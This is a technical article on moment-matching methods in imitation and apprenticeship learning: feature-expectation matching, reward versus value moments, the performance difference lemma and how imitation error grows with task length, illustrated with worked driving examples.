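# Moment Matching in Imitation and Apprenticeship Learning

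## What it means to imitate an expert by matching moments

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a learner learns to act from recordings of an expert. The learner sees the expert's decisions but not the reward, the score used to judge the outcome. Moment matching is a family of methods for this problem. An engineer picks a class of functions that each measure something about behavior, such as the time a car spends in its lane, and trains the learner until each function's average, called its moment, is the same for learner and expert. If the unknown reward is one of those functions, the learner then earns the same average reward as the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) showed in *Of Moments and Matching* that many earlier imitation methods fit this description.

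Driving is the usual example. Most adults can demonstrate it, but Abbeel and Ng wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that they could not confidently specify a reward for driving well, because it would need exact weights for following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and much else. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), modern self-driving systems first imitate human drivers to reach ordinary competence, then use reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) for rare and dangerous cases.

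### The car, the driver and the score

A car drives for T steps, the horizon. At each step it is in a state s, which might include the camera image, its speed and the positions of nearby cars, and it takes an action a, a setting of the wheel and pedals. The next state depends on both, and partly on chance. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in every state, so running π produces a random trajectory of T states and actions. A reward function r(s, a) scores each step with a number between −1 and 1, and the performance of the policy is its expected total:

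J(π) = 𝔼_π[ r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

The expert is a human driver who follows a policy π_E. The learner has only N recorded trajectories from this policy, called demonstrations. It must find a policy π that makes the imitation gap, J(π_E) − J(π), small without observing the reward r.

The gap measures the car against this particular driver. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the expert may be any policy, optimal or not, so a gap of zero can mean that the car is faithfully imitating a bad driver. The gap also compares only averages. A car that scores 5 on every trip has the same J as one that scores 0 on half its trips and 10 on the others, though most passengers would care about the difference. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets the stricter target of matching the whole distribution of total reward.

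Three more functions describe how much a single decision matters. The value V_t^π(s) is the expected total reward from step t to the end when π starts in state s. The action-value Q_t^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and π chooses the rest. The advantage A_t^π(s, a) = Q_t^π(s, a) − V_t^π(s) is the expected reward gained or lost by taking a at step t instead of an action chosen by π.

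Suppose the reward is 1 for each step on the road and 0 otherwise, and the driver always stays on the road. With five steps left, V is 5. If a swerve puts the car on the verge for one step and the driver then steers back, Q is 4 and the advantage is −1. If the same steering error happens beside a ditch and the car goes in and stays there, Q is 0 and the advantage is −5.

### Copying the driver's actions

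The most direct method is behavioral cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the driver's action in that state as its label. In the simplest version, the driver always acts the same way in the same state, and the engineer picks the policy that disagrees with the recorded actions on the fewest steps. A common alternative is to pick the policy that gives those actions the highest probability. Cloning needs no simulator and no further help from the driver. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces it to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work, in which a small neural network learned to map coarse camera images to steering angles and drove a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle.

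A policy can match the recorded actions with low error and still drive badly. Bagnell describes a driving video game in which a cloned policy left the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixed this. A small steering error took the car to a position that the recordings hardly covered, where another error was more likely. The choice of what to copy can also cause problems. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) gives an example in which half the demonstrations pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and the learner steers down the middle and hits the tree. This happens when the policy can output only one steering angle per state, and it can be avoided with a policy that can copy both routes by splitting its probability between left and right.

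Exact copying may also be more than the task requires. If going left and going right earn the same reward, a car that always goes left has an imitation gap of zero while behaving quite differently from its teacher. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes the more general point that a learner can match the demonstrator's reward without matching the demonstrator's distribution of actions, if the unknown reward belongs to a suitably small class.

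### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng had built a method on such a class in 2004. The engineer chooses k features φ(s, a), each between 0 and 1, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), with unknown weights w. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the weights come out in front:

J(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = 𝔼_π[ φ(s_1, a_1) + … + φ(s_T, a_T) ]

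The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of the policy. (Abbeel and Ng used an endless task with discounted rewards; the finite version works in the same way.) Averaging the feature totals over the N demonstrations gives an estimate of the driver's vector μ_E. The imitation gap is then

J(π_E) − J(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π))

and if the two vectors are equal, the gap is zero for every w.

Take a trip of ten steps and two features. One is 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane, the other is 1 when it follows the car ahead too closely. The driver averages eight steps in the lane and one step too close, so μ_E = (8, 1). A half-trained learner has μ = (6, 3). The difference is (2, −2), and what it costs depends on the weights:

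| Weights w | Driver's total | Learner's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| (0.707, −0.707) | 4.95 | 2.12 | 2.83 |

Since w is unknown, the safe course is to consider the w that makes the gap largest. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is the largest single difference, 2. If w may be any vector of Euclidean length at most 1, the worst w points in the direction of the difference vector (2, −2), and the gap is that vector's length, about 2.83. Abbeel and Ng assumed the first condition but ran their algorithm with the second. This is safe because every w that meets the first condition also meets the second, but the resulting bound is looser.

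The learner does not have to find the true reward weights w. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as the main practical gain, because the learner only has to match the feature expectations within a small tolerance, whereas recovering the true weights is difficult because many rewards explain the same behavior.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm looked for a policy that matched 15 features of the driving. For the courteous style, the match was close. The driver spent 59.8 percent of the time in the right-hand lane and the learned policy spent 60.4 percent, with almost no collisions in either case. For a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the driver was in collision 11.7 percent of the time and the policy 13.3 percent, but the driver spent 46.7 percent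 of the time in the middle lane and the policy only 32.0 percent. The policy would therefore score higher than the driver under a reward for collisions alone, and almost 15 percentage points lower under a reward for time in the middle lane alone. The experiment had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could report only the moments and their judgment, from watching the results, that the policies had reproduced the styles.

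### From features to any class of test functions

The worst-case gap in the car example is an instance of a general way to measure the distance between two probability distributions. For distributions P and Q and a class F of functions, the integral probability metric (IPM) is

IPM_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | 𝔼_P[f] − 𝔼_Q[f] |

where "sup" is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. Müller (1997) gave a unified study of such distances under this name. When F contains −f along with every f, the absolute value is redundant, as Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, point out, because reversing the sign of f reverses the sign of the difference.

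Let P and Q be the distributions of whole trajectories under the driver and the learner, and let F contain the weighted feature totals w·(φ(s_1, a_1) + … + φ(s_T, a_T)) for all weight vectors w whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1. The expected value of such a total is w·μ_E for the driver and w·μ for the learner, so the IPM is the maximum of |w·(μ_E − μ)| over these w, which is 2 in the example. Dividing by the ten steps gives the matching error per step, ε = 0.2, so the worst-case gap is εT.

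Nothing in the argument depends on the test functions being linear. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of any function f(s, a) over a trajectory of π, so that J(π) is J(π, r). If F contains r, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f in F of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ]

simply because r is one of the candidates in the maximum. The right-hand side does not involve the unknown reward, so a learner can try to minimize it:

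min over π, max over f in F, of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ]

This is a two-player zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the test function on which that policy scores furthest below the expert. If F contains the negative of each of its functions, the maximum gap is never below zero, and the expert's own policy makes it exactly zero.

In the car example, the second player can respond to the policy (6, 3) with weights (1, 0), which reward lane-keeping alone. If the policy improves only its lane-keeping and moves to (8, 3), the second player switches to (0, −1), a penalty for following too closely, and the worst-case gap is still 2. Only a policy at (8, 1) brings the gap to zero. The game can be written in several equivalent ways. Swamy and colleagues treat f as a cost, which reverses the signs, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse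 Reinforcement Learning*, make the choice of reward the outer optimization and add a bonus for randomness in the policy.

The second player's task also amounts to classification, and a test function trained for it is called a discriminator. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano interprets Abbeel and Ng's guessed reward as a classifier that separates the human from every policy found so far, and the next policy as an attempt to pass for human. Sriperumbudur and colleagues had proved that the IPM is the negative of the lowest risk (expected loss) that a classifier from F can achieve in telling the two distributions apart.

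### The assumption about the reward

The bound assumes that F contains the true reward r, or something close to it. If some f in F differs from r by at most δ in every state and action, replacing r with f changes the expert's total and the learner's total by at most δT each, so the bound grows by 2δT. With ten steps and δ = 0.05, that adds 1 to a worst-case gap of 2. Abbeel and Ng noted that the bound weakens gradually in this way when rewards are not quite linear in the features, and Syed and Schapire included the loss in their analysis in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* as "representation error".

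Omitting a relevant test function is worse than matching the moments approximately, because the resulting error doesn't show up in the moments. If the driver slows down for pedestrians but no test function depends on pedestrians, a car can match the driver's moments (8, 1) exactly and still run people over.

One remedy is to enlarge F. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, F can express any reward, as Abbeel and Ng observed. But a larger class is harder to work with on limited data. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the IPM is the total variation distance, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that its estimate from samples need not approach the true distance as the number of samples grows. For example, when states are continuous, two sets of recordings from the same driver share no exact state. Some function therefore equals 1 on all of the first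 set and −1 on all of the second, so the estimated distance is as large as possible even though the driver is the same. Classes that limit how quickly f can change, such as the one behind the Wasserstein distance, avoid this problem.

A large class can also make the learner try to match things that do not matter. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot learn to. Checking whether the player collects stars then becomes the best way to tell the human from the learner. A learner trained to pass that test may chase stars and end with few points, although it could have scored as well as the human.

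Prior knowledge can usefully shrink the class F of possible rewards. Syed and Schapire observed that a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations does neither much better nor much worse than the expert. They therefore assumed that the engineer knows the sign of each reward weight. Suppose that lane-keeping never lowers the reward and close following never raises it, and consider a car with feature expectations (9, 0). Under every admissible reward whose absolute weights sum to 1, this car beats the driver's (8, 1) by exactly 1. If the class also included the opposite signs, the same improvement would count as a matching error of 1 over the trip. However, if the engineer gets a sign wrong, F excludes the true reward.

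A class of rewards that contains the true reward does not by itself guarantee that the learner can find a good policy by imitation. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved this in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* for tasks of more than one step, even when the learner can ask the expert questions.

### What the learner can observe

The two terms of the game call for different data. Demonstrations are enough to estimate J(π_E, f), but J(π, f) is an average over the learner's own trajectories, and somebody has to let the car drive to find it. Swamy distinguishes three situations:

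- Demonstrations only. The driver records some laps and leaves, and the learner has nothing else. Behavioral cloning works under these conditions.
- Demonstrations and a simulator, or a real track. The learner can drive and compare its own trajectories with the recorded ones, so it can play the game exactly as written above.
- An expert who answers questions. The learner drives, and the driver says what he would have done in each state that it reached. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects these corrections over many rounds and trains on all of them together.

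The names for these settings vary. Swamy calls the second "online" and the third "interactive", but Foster and colleagues use "online" for the setting with a responsive expert.

Swamy and colleagues use a different kind of moment for each kind of access. With a simulator, the learner can match moments of the per-step reward. Without one, it can only compare its actions with the driver's in the states the driver visited. Its test functions must then represent action-values, because a single action in one of those states may decide the rest of the trip.

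## Choosing what to match: rewards or values

An engineer can measure the imitation gap by comparing either rewards or action-values. Both give the same number if the true reward is known. Otherwise, they require different data, and the engineer has to supply a different class of test functions for each.

Feature matching uses the reward comparison, which covers whole trajectories. If the car swerves at step 2 and lies in a ditch until the end, a test function that penalizes ditches counts every step the car spends there.

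Without a simulator or a track, nobody can observe those steps, so the action-value of the swerve has to carry their expected cost.

### The performance difference lemma

The link between the two comparisons is the performance difference lemma:

J(π_E) − J(π) = sum over t from 1 to T of 𝔼_{π_E}[ A_t^π(s_t, a_t) ]

The right-hand side is a sum over the steps of the driver's trip. Each term is the advantage of his action over the learner's choice in the same state, assuming the learner drives from the next step onward. Most papers credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), although *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) also cites an equation in a 1960 book by Ronald Howard.

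Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give a short proof. Suppose the human drives the first k steps of a trip and the learner drives the rest. The learner drives the whole way when k = 0, and the human does when k = T, so the imitation gap is the sum of the changes in expected reward as k rises from 0 to T, one step at a time. Raising k − 1 to k changes only who acts at step k, because in both cases the human drives before that step and the learner drives after it. The change is therefore the expected value of Q_k^π(s_k, a_k) − V_k^π(s_k) in the states the human reaches, which is the advantage in the formula. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, reaches the same result by splitting off one step at a time from the start of the trip.

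The lemma holds for any two policies, so the driver and the learner can trade places:

J(π_E) − J(π) = − sum over t from 1 to T of 𝔼_π[ A_t^{π_E}(s_t, a_t) ]

This version follows the learner. It adds up how much worse the learner's action is than the driver's at each step, assuming the driver takes over at the next step.

### Three payoffs

Swamy and colleagues turn the direct difference in rewards and the two versions of the lemma into games by replacing the unknown reward or action-value with a test function f. Write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) when π chooses the action. With all sums running over the T steps, the payoffs are

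U1(π, f) = (1/T) ( 𝔼_{π_E}[ Σ f(s_t, a_t) ] − 𝔼_π[ Σ f(s_t, a_t) ] )

U2(π, f) = (1/T) 𝔼_{π_E}[ Σ ( f(s_t, a_t) − f(s_t, π) ) ]

U3(π, f) = (1/T) 𝔼_π[ Σ ( f(s_t, π_E) − f(s_t, a_t) ) ]

(Swamy and colleagues use the opposite signs.)

U1 compares the driver's trips with the learner's trips, each in its own states. U2 uses only the states the driver visited and compares his recorded action in each state with what the learner would do. U3 uses only the states the learner visits and compares its action in each state with what the driver would do. Action-values also depend on the number of steps left, so for U2 and U3 the state includes the step number.

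| Payoff | What it matches | Simulator or real runs | Expert queries | Range of f | Known methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Reward moments | Yes | No | −1 to 1 | GAIL, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning |
| U2 | Off-policy value moments | No | No | −T to T | Behavioral cloning, ValueDICE |
| U3 | On-policy value moments | Yes | Yes | Largest action-value of the expert, at most T, with either sign | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

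Value functions have a wider range than rewards, so the average mismatch can be small even when one action ruins the rest of the task. As the task gets longer, the guarantee for off-policy value matching therefore weakens faster than the guarantee for reward matching.

### A two-state example

A trip lasts three steps and starts on the road. On the road, the car can go straight and stay there, or swerve and start the next step in a ditch. Once in the ditch, it can only wait there until the trip ends. The reward is 1 for each step that begins on the road and 0 for each step in the ditch. The driver always goes straight. The learner swerves with probability 0.1 at each step that begins on the road.

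The driver earns 3. The learner is on the road with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at the three steps, so it earns 2.71 on average and the gap is 0.29. The action-values on the road are:

| Step | Learner: straight | Learner: swerve | Learner: average | Driver: straight | Driver: swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.71 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The off-policy sum uses the learner's values in the driver's states. The driver is always on the road and always goes straight, so his advantages are 2.9 − 2.71 = 0.19, then 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, then 0. They add up to 0.29.

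The on-policy sum uses the driver's values in the learner's states. A swerve at step 1 loses 2 and happens with probability 0.1. A swerve at step 2 loses 1 and happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A swerve at step 3 loses nothing, because the trip is over. The total is 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29.

The states and the values have to come from different policies. Taking both from the learner gives 1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.28, which is close but wrong. Kakade and Langford use this kind of quantity, which they call the policy advantage, to predict what happens when a small share α of a new policy is mixed into an old one. The prediction's error is of order α².

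A learner that does not know the reward has to work with the worst case. If any reward between −1 and 1 is possible, the worst one gives 1 for going straight on the road and −1 for everything else. The learner goes straight on the road with probability 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 at the three steps, so its total falls short of the driver's by 0.2 + 0.38 + 0.542 = 1.122. The other two sums also equal 1.122 when computed with the exact action-values for this reward, because the lemma holds for every reward.

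Now suppose the engineer knows only the range of the action-values and allows every function between −3 and 3. The worst function assigns 3 to going straight on the road and −3 to swerving. In a road state, the driver's action scores 3 and the learner's scores 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, a difference of 0.6. The driver spends three steps on the road, so the off-policy total is 1.8. The learner spends 2.71 steps there on average, so the on-policy total is 1.626.

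| Test functions allowed | Reward moments | Off-policy values | On-policy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward or its action-values | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| All rewards between −1 and 1, or their exact action-values | 1.122 | 1.122 | 1.122 |
| All functions in the range | 1.122 | 1.8 | 1.626 |

These are totals over the trip. Dividing the last row by three, the number of steps, gives the worst-case payoffs U1 = 0.374, U2 = 0.6 and U3 = 0.542.

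### Why value classes are harder to specify

The value totals in the last row are too large because many functions between −3 and 3 cannot be action-values. At the last step, for example, the values of two actions can differ by at most 2, but under the worst function they differ by 6. To remove such functions, the engineer has to know which functions can be action-values, and that depends on more than the reward.

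An action-value also depends on the dynamics and the policy. If the car could leave the ditch after one step, the driver's value for swerving at step 1 would be 2 instead of 1, under the same reward. If the learner swerved half the time, its value for going straight at step 1 would be 2.5 instead of 2.9. An off-policy class therefore needs an action-value for every combination of a possible reward and a policy that the learner might adopt. Swamy and colleagues observe that such a class can be far more complex than the class of rewards. The on-policy class is smaller because it contains only the driver's action-values.

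Moulin and colleagues make the off-policy class manageable with an assumption about the environment. They assume that the engineer knows features φ(s, a) such that the action-value of every policy is a weighted sum of them. The off-policy gap then depends only on the vector

g = 𝔼_{π_E}[ φ(s, a) − φ(s, π) ]

Making g small resembles Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature expectations, except that both averages are over the driver's states, so the learner never has to drive. But this requires a stronger assumption, because both the reward and the consequences of actions must be linear in the features.

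In return, their method, SPOIL, does not need a policy class that contains the expert. Moulin and colleagues consider this useful for human demonstrators, whose behavior can change over time or depend on things the recorded state leaves out. They tested the method in a random environment with 500 states and 1,000 actions but only seven features. SPOIL imitated both a simple expert and a neural-network expert well. Behavioral cloning did much worse on the neural-network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. They built this environment to be simpler than the expert's policy, and they add that an environment more complex than the policy is not unusual and would probably favor cloning.

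### Where the known methods belong

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a neural network to distinguish the learner's trajectories from the expert's. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the most random policy that matches the expert's feature expectations. Both compare the learner's trajectories with the expert's, so they belong with U1.

ValueDICE also starts from a comparison of whole trajectories, but it then changes variables. It writes the test function as

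f(s_t, a_t) = v(s_t, a_t) − 𝔼[ v(s_{t+1}, π) ]

where v is zero after the last step. Along the learner's own trips, each term cancels against the next, and only the average of v(s_1, π) at the start remains. The demonstrations already contain starting states, so the learner does not have to drive. ValueDICE measures differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not an IPM. Swamy and colleagues show that the same substitution in the reward game gives exactly the off-policy value game, with v in the role of the learner's action-value.

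Unlike the other off-policy methods, behavioral cloning doesn't search for a worst test function. Swamy describes non-adversarial methods as games in which the discriminator has only one function to choose from. If the driver always acts the same way in the same state, we can write this function as f(s, a) = 1 when a is the driver's action in s, and 0 otherwise. Then U2(π, f) is the fraction of steps on which the learner disagrees with the driver, which is the error that the simplest form of cloning minimizes.

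Matching on this test function limits the mismatch on all the others, which matching on a single function usually doesn't do. Any function between −T and T gives two actions values that are at most 2T apart, and the learner's and driver's values differ only when their actions do. So if the learner disagrees with the driver on a fraction ε of the steps, U2 is at most 2Tε for every such function. Cloning by maximizing the probability p of the recorded actions also limits disagreement, because the probability of disagreeing, 1 − p, is never larger than −log p.

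DAgger relates to U3 in the same way. It counts disagreements with the expert in states that the learner reached, regardless of their consequences. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. If the learner drives off the edge at once, the expert becomes easy to imitate, because the expert would go straight from then on. A learner that only minimizes disagreement may settle on this policy.

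AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) measures the cost directly. The learner drives until a random step, the car takes an exploratory action, and the expert drives the rest of the trip. The total cost from the exploratory action to the end is a sample of the expert's action-value. This requires more from the expert than DAgger, where the expert only names an action.

The expert's values can also mislead a less skilled learner. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a narrow road between cliffs is the fast way to the goal, and a longer road is safe. Turning onto the narrow road has a high value if the expert drives it. A learner that cannot drive it will still learn to turn there, and will eventually fall off a cliff.

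### Mixing rewards and values

The pairings of test functions and payoffs above are not the only possible ones. Swamy and colleagues also put value functions into U1, which compares whole trips. Since the average of Q_t^π over the learner's own actions equals the average of V_t^π over its states, the performance difference lemma can be rewritten as

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ ( 𝔼_{π_E}[Q_t^π] − 𝔼_π[Q_t^π] ) − Σ ( 𝔼_{π_E}[V_t^π] − 𝔼_π[V_t^π] )

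Each of the two sums is a difference in moments between the driver's trips and the learner's, so the gap is at most twice the largest such difference. In the example, the first sum is 5.9 − 5.23 = 0.67 and the second is 5.61 − 5.23 = 0.38. Subtracting them gives the true gap of 0.29, but the bound based on the larger one alone is 2 × 0.67 = 1.34. These mixed moments can be harder to match than reward moments, and Swamy and colleagues find no better guarantee for matching them. Mixed moments are useful in tasks without recorded actions, because V depends only on the state.

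An action-value can also be partly expanded into the expected reward over the next few steps plus the action-value at the step after those, so one test function can represent the near-term rewards and another the remaining value. Expanding it completely leaves only rewards, and the learner can then train backward from the last step, matching the sum of future rewards at each step. According to Swamy and colleagues, this may be simpler when rewards are sparse, but it produces a separate policy for every step and has the same guarantee as off-policy value matching. The expanded rewards have to come from a simulator or a model, because the recordings do not include what would have followed actions the driver did not take.

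### Imitation without recorded actions

A video of someone driving shows where the car went but not how the driver moved the wheel and pedals. Inferring the missing actions from pairs of successive states is not well defined in general, as Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*. If two actions can lead to the same next state, the probability that the driver took one of them depends on the driver's policy, which has yet to be learned.

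Their method, FAIL (Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning), matches the distribution of states instead. It assumes that the cost depends only on the final state and learns a separate policy for each step, in order. To train the policy for step t, the learner runs the policies it already has for the earlier steps, takes a random action, and records the next state. It then reweights these samples to estimate the distribution of next states under each candidate policy, and picks the policy whose distribution is closest to the expert's at step t + 1. The distance is an IPM, and its test functions must include the expert's value function for that step.

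That condition alone is not enough, because mismatches carry over from step to step. Let g be a test function for step t + 1, and let Γg(s) be the expected value of g one step after s when the expert acts. If the learner copies the expert's action probabilities at step t exactly, its mismatch on g at step t + 1 equals its mismatch on Γg at step t. If the class for step t contains Γg, the learner has already made this mismatch small. Otherwise, a mismatch that the class did not detect at step t can show up at step t + 1. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance from any Γg to the nearest function in the class for step t. Sun and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most T²ε plus T² times an averaged version of this error.

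Enlarging the class of test functions reduces the Bellman error, but the class of all bounded functions shares the sampling problem of the total variation distance. Sun and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which, with this class, the right policy and a wrong one look equally far from the expert. If the environment and the expert's policy change smoothly with the state, the Bellman error vanishes with a smaller class, the bounded functions that change at a matching rate. Having the expert take over for one step in states the learner reaches also removes the error and improves the bound to Tε.

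Seeing an expert's states, even without the actions, can greatly reduce the number of episodes a learner needs. In one family of tree-shaped tasks, any reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows like 2^T, but a learner with a single recorded sequence of the expert's states can find the expert's policy in a number of episodes proportional to T.

Sun and colleagues tested FAIL on simulated control tasks against a version of GAIL that did not use actions. FAIL did much better on two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching a target, and better on a reaching task that gave a reward at every step. On Swimmer, which had 100 steps instead of 50, GAIL was better in some settings. Sun and colleagues attribute FAIL's better results to matching each step separately, which preserves the order of events, whereas GAIL matches an average over the whole trajectory. But learning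 a separate policy for every step takes more samples on long tasks. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (2024) puts FAIL to a different use, training a policy to reach the same states as an existing dataset that has no recorded actions.

### What expectations leave out

All these methods compare expected totals, so a learner can match every reward moment exactly and still take different risks from the expert. Suppose a trip has three steps. The first earns nothing. At the second, a traffic light is green or red with equal probability, and green earns 1 while red earns 0. At the third, driving fast earns 1 and driving slowly earns 0. The driver goes slowly after a green light and fast after a red one, so he earns exactly 1 on every trip.

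A learner that sees only its current position and the step number can't tell on the last stretch what color the light was. If it drives fast half the time, it visits every state and takes every action as often as the driver does, so its imitation gap is zero for every per-step reward. But its total is 0 on a quarter of trips, 1 on half and 2 on a quarter. This total differs from the driver's total of 1 by 0.5 on average, and no other probability of driving fast reduces the difference.

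*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (by Lazzati and Metelli) measures such differences with the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of total reward. For the two distributions here, this distance is 0.5. Earlier risk-sensitive methods matched the mean and the conditional value at risk, which is the average total reward over the worst fraction α of trips. If the Wasserstein distance is ε, the means differ by at most ε and the conditional values at risk by at most ε/α, for every α.

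Requiring the learner to match the probability of every exact total would be too strict. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some tasks the number of demonstrations needed for this grows exponentially with T, even if the learner knows the environment and the reward. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it treats nearly equal totals as close.

The learner in the example fails because it doesn't remember the light, but it wouldn't need to remember the whole trip to succeed. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy can exactly match the expert's distribution of total rewards if it chooses actions based on the step, the state and the reward earned so far. To keep the number of cases small, they round each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds at most Tθ to the distance. One of their algorithms, RS-BC, counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of step, state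 and rounded total. The other, RS-KT, also uses a known model of the environment and needs far fewer demonstrations.

Both algorithms need the expert's reward to keep the running total. If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the distribution of totals for every possible reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli show that a modest number of demonstrations can still be enough, but their method needs a known model of the environment and an oracle that solves the resulting optimization problem.

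## How a matching error grows with the length of the task

A learner that matches the expert's moments exactly has no imitation gap, but training usually leaves a small mismatch. The size of the resulting gap depends on the length of the task, which moments the learner matched, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

### Three upper bounds

The payoffs U1, U2 and U3 are all averages over the T steps. If the class of test functions contains the true reward, or the true action-value, then the gap is at most T times the worst payoff:

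J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T · max over f in F of U(π, f)

Every bound gets its first factor of T from this line and the rest from the size of the payoff. Let m be the largest difference that a single step can contribute, and let the matching error ε be the worst payoff as a fraction of m. The gap is at most εmT, and the bounds for the three kinds of moments differ only in m.

- Reward moments: the test functions lie between −1 and 1, so the scores of expert and learner at one step differ by at most 2. The gap is at most 2εT.
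- Off-policy value moments: the test functions lie between −T and T, so two actions can differ by 2T. The gap is at most 2εT².
- On-policy value moments: the test functions stand for the expert's own action-values. Two actions then differ by at most the recoverability constant H, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The gap is at most εHT.

Ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.1, 10 and 0.5 when T = 100, ε = 0.001 and H = 5. Doubling the trip to 200 steps raises them to 0.2, 40 and 1.

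Swamy and colleagues prove these bounds for any optimizer that nearly solves the matching game, meaning neither player could gain much by changing strategy. The learner could always switch to the expert's policy, which scores zero against every test function. Because that switch would gain it little, its worst payoff must already be close to zero.

For behavioral cloning, the quadratic bound is older. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for costs between 0 and 1. If a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's states, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. They also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which the cost grows quadratically. A learner predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. After a mistake, its wrong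 output becomes the next input, and its answers stay wrong until a second mistake corrects them. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 symbols, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, against 0.1 if mistakes did not spread.

(Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with a log-probability loss can avoid this dependence on T in some settings, although Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, proved that the number of demonstrations can grow exponentially with T when the expert is noisy.)

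### A mistake that nobody can undo

Swamy and colleagues use a small task called CLIFF to show that the bounds cannot be improved much. A car drives along the edge of a cliff. At each step it can keep to the road or go over, and if it goes over, it stays at the bottom. There is a penalty of 1 for going over and another 1 for every later step. The driver being imitated always keeps to the road.

Suppose a learner drives off the cliff at the first step with probability p and otherwise drives perfectly. If it falls, it incurs a loss of 1 at each of the T steps, so its imitation gap is pT.

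A reward test function can penalize the learner for every step at the bottom. The mismatch at each step is a fraction p of the maximum, so ε = p. The off-policy comparison covers only the driver's T states on the road. The learner disagrees with the driver in one of them, with probability p, so the average mismatch is ε = p/T.

With a matching error of 0.001 over 100 steps, p can therefore be 0.001 for reward moments and 0.1 for off-policy value moments, which gives gaps of 0.1 and 10 respectively. For general T, the gaps are εT and εT², which agree with the upper bounds up to a factor of 2.

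For on-policy value moments, Swamy and colleagues give a lower bound of only εT, which leaves a factor of H unexplained. The same learner explains this factor. In CLIFF, H equals T because a learner that falls loses T even if the expert then takes over. The learner makes its one mistake at the first step, and no action matters after a fall, so its on-policy error is also p/T. The gap pT is therefore exactly εHT. In a task where a mistake reduces the return by less, a learner that errs only at the first step loses pH, which is again εHT.

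### A mistake that the expert can undo

Mistakes are easier to correct in the LOOP task. A car is either in its lane or on the shoulder, and each step on the shoulder adds a penalty of 1. A careless action in the lane puts the car on the shoulder at the next step, but steering back returns it to the lane at once. The driver starts in the lane and never leaves it.

A cloned learner drifts onto the shoulder with probability 0.01 per step. The recordings contain no state on the shoulder, so nothing in its training tells it what to do there. If it simply holds the wheel straight, as the driver always did, it stays on the shoulder until the end. It is still in the lane at step t with probability 0.99^(t−1), so over 100 steps it spends

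100 − (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^99) ≈ 36.6

steps on the shoulder. Now let the driver correct the learner in the states it reaches, until it errs with probability 0.01 on the shoulder as well as in the lane. At every step after the first, the chance of being on the shoulder is 0.01, and the expected time there is 0.99 steps.

Cloning does badly here, even though one action repairs any mistake, because the learner hasn't learned to take that action. The off-policy bound reflects this because it depends on the learner's action-values, whereas the on-policy bound depends on the expert's.

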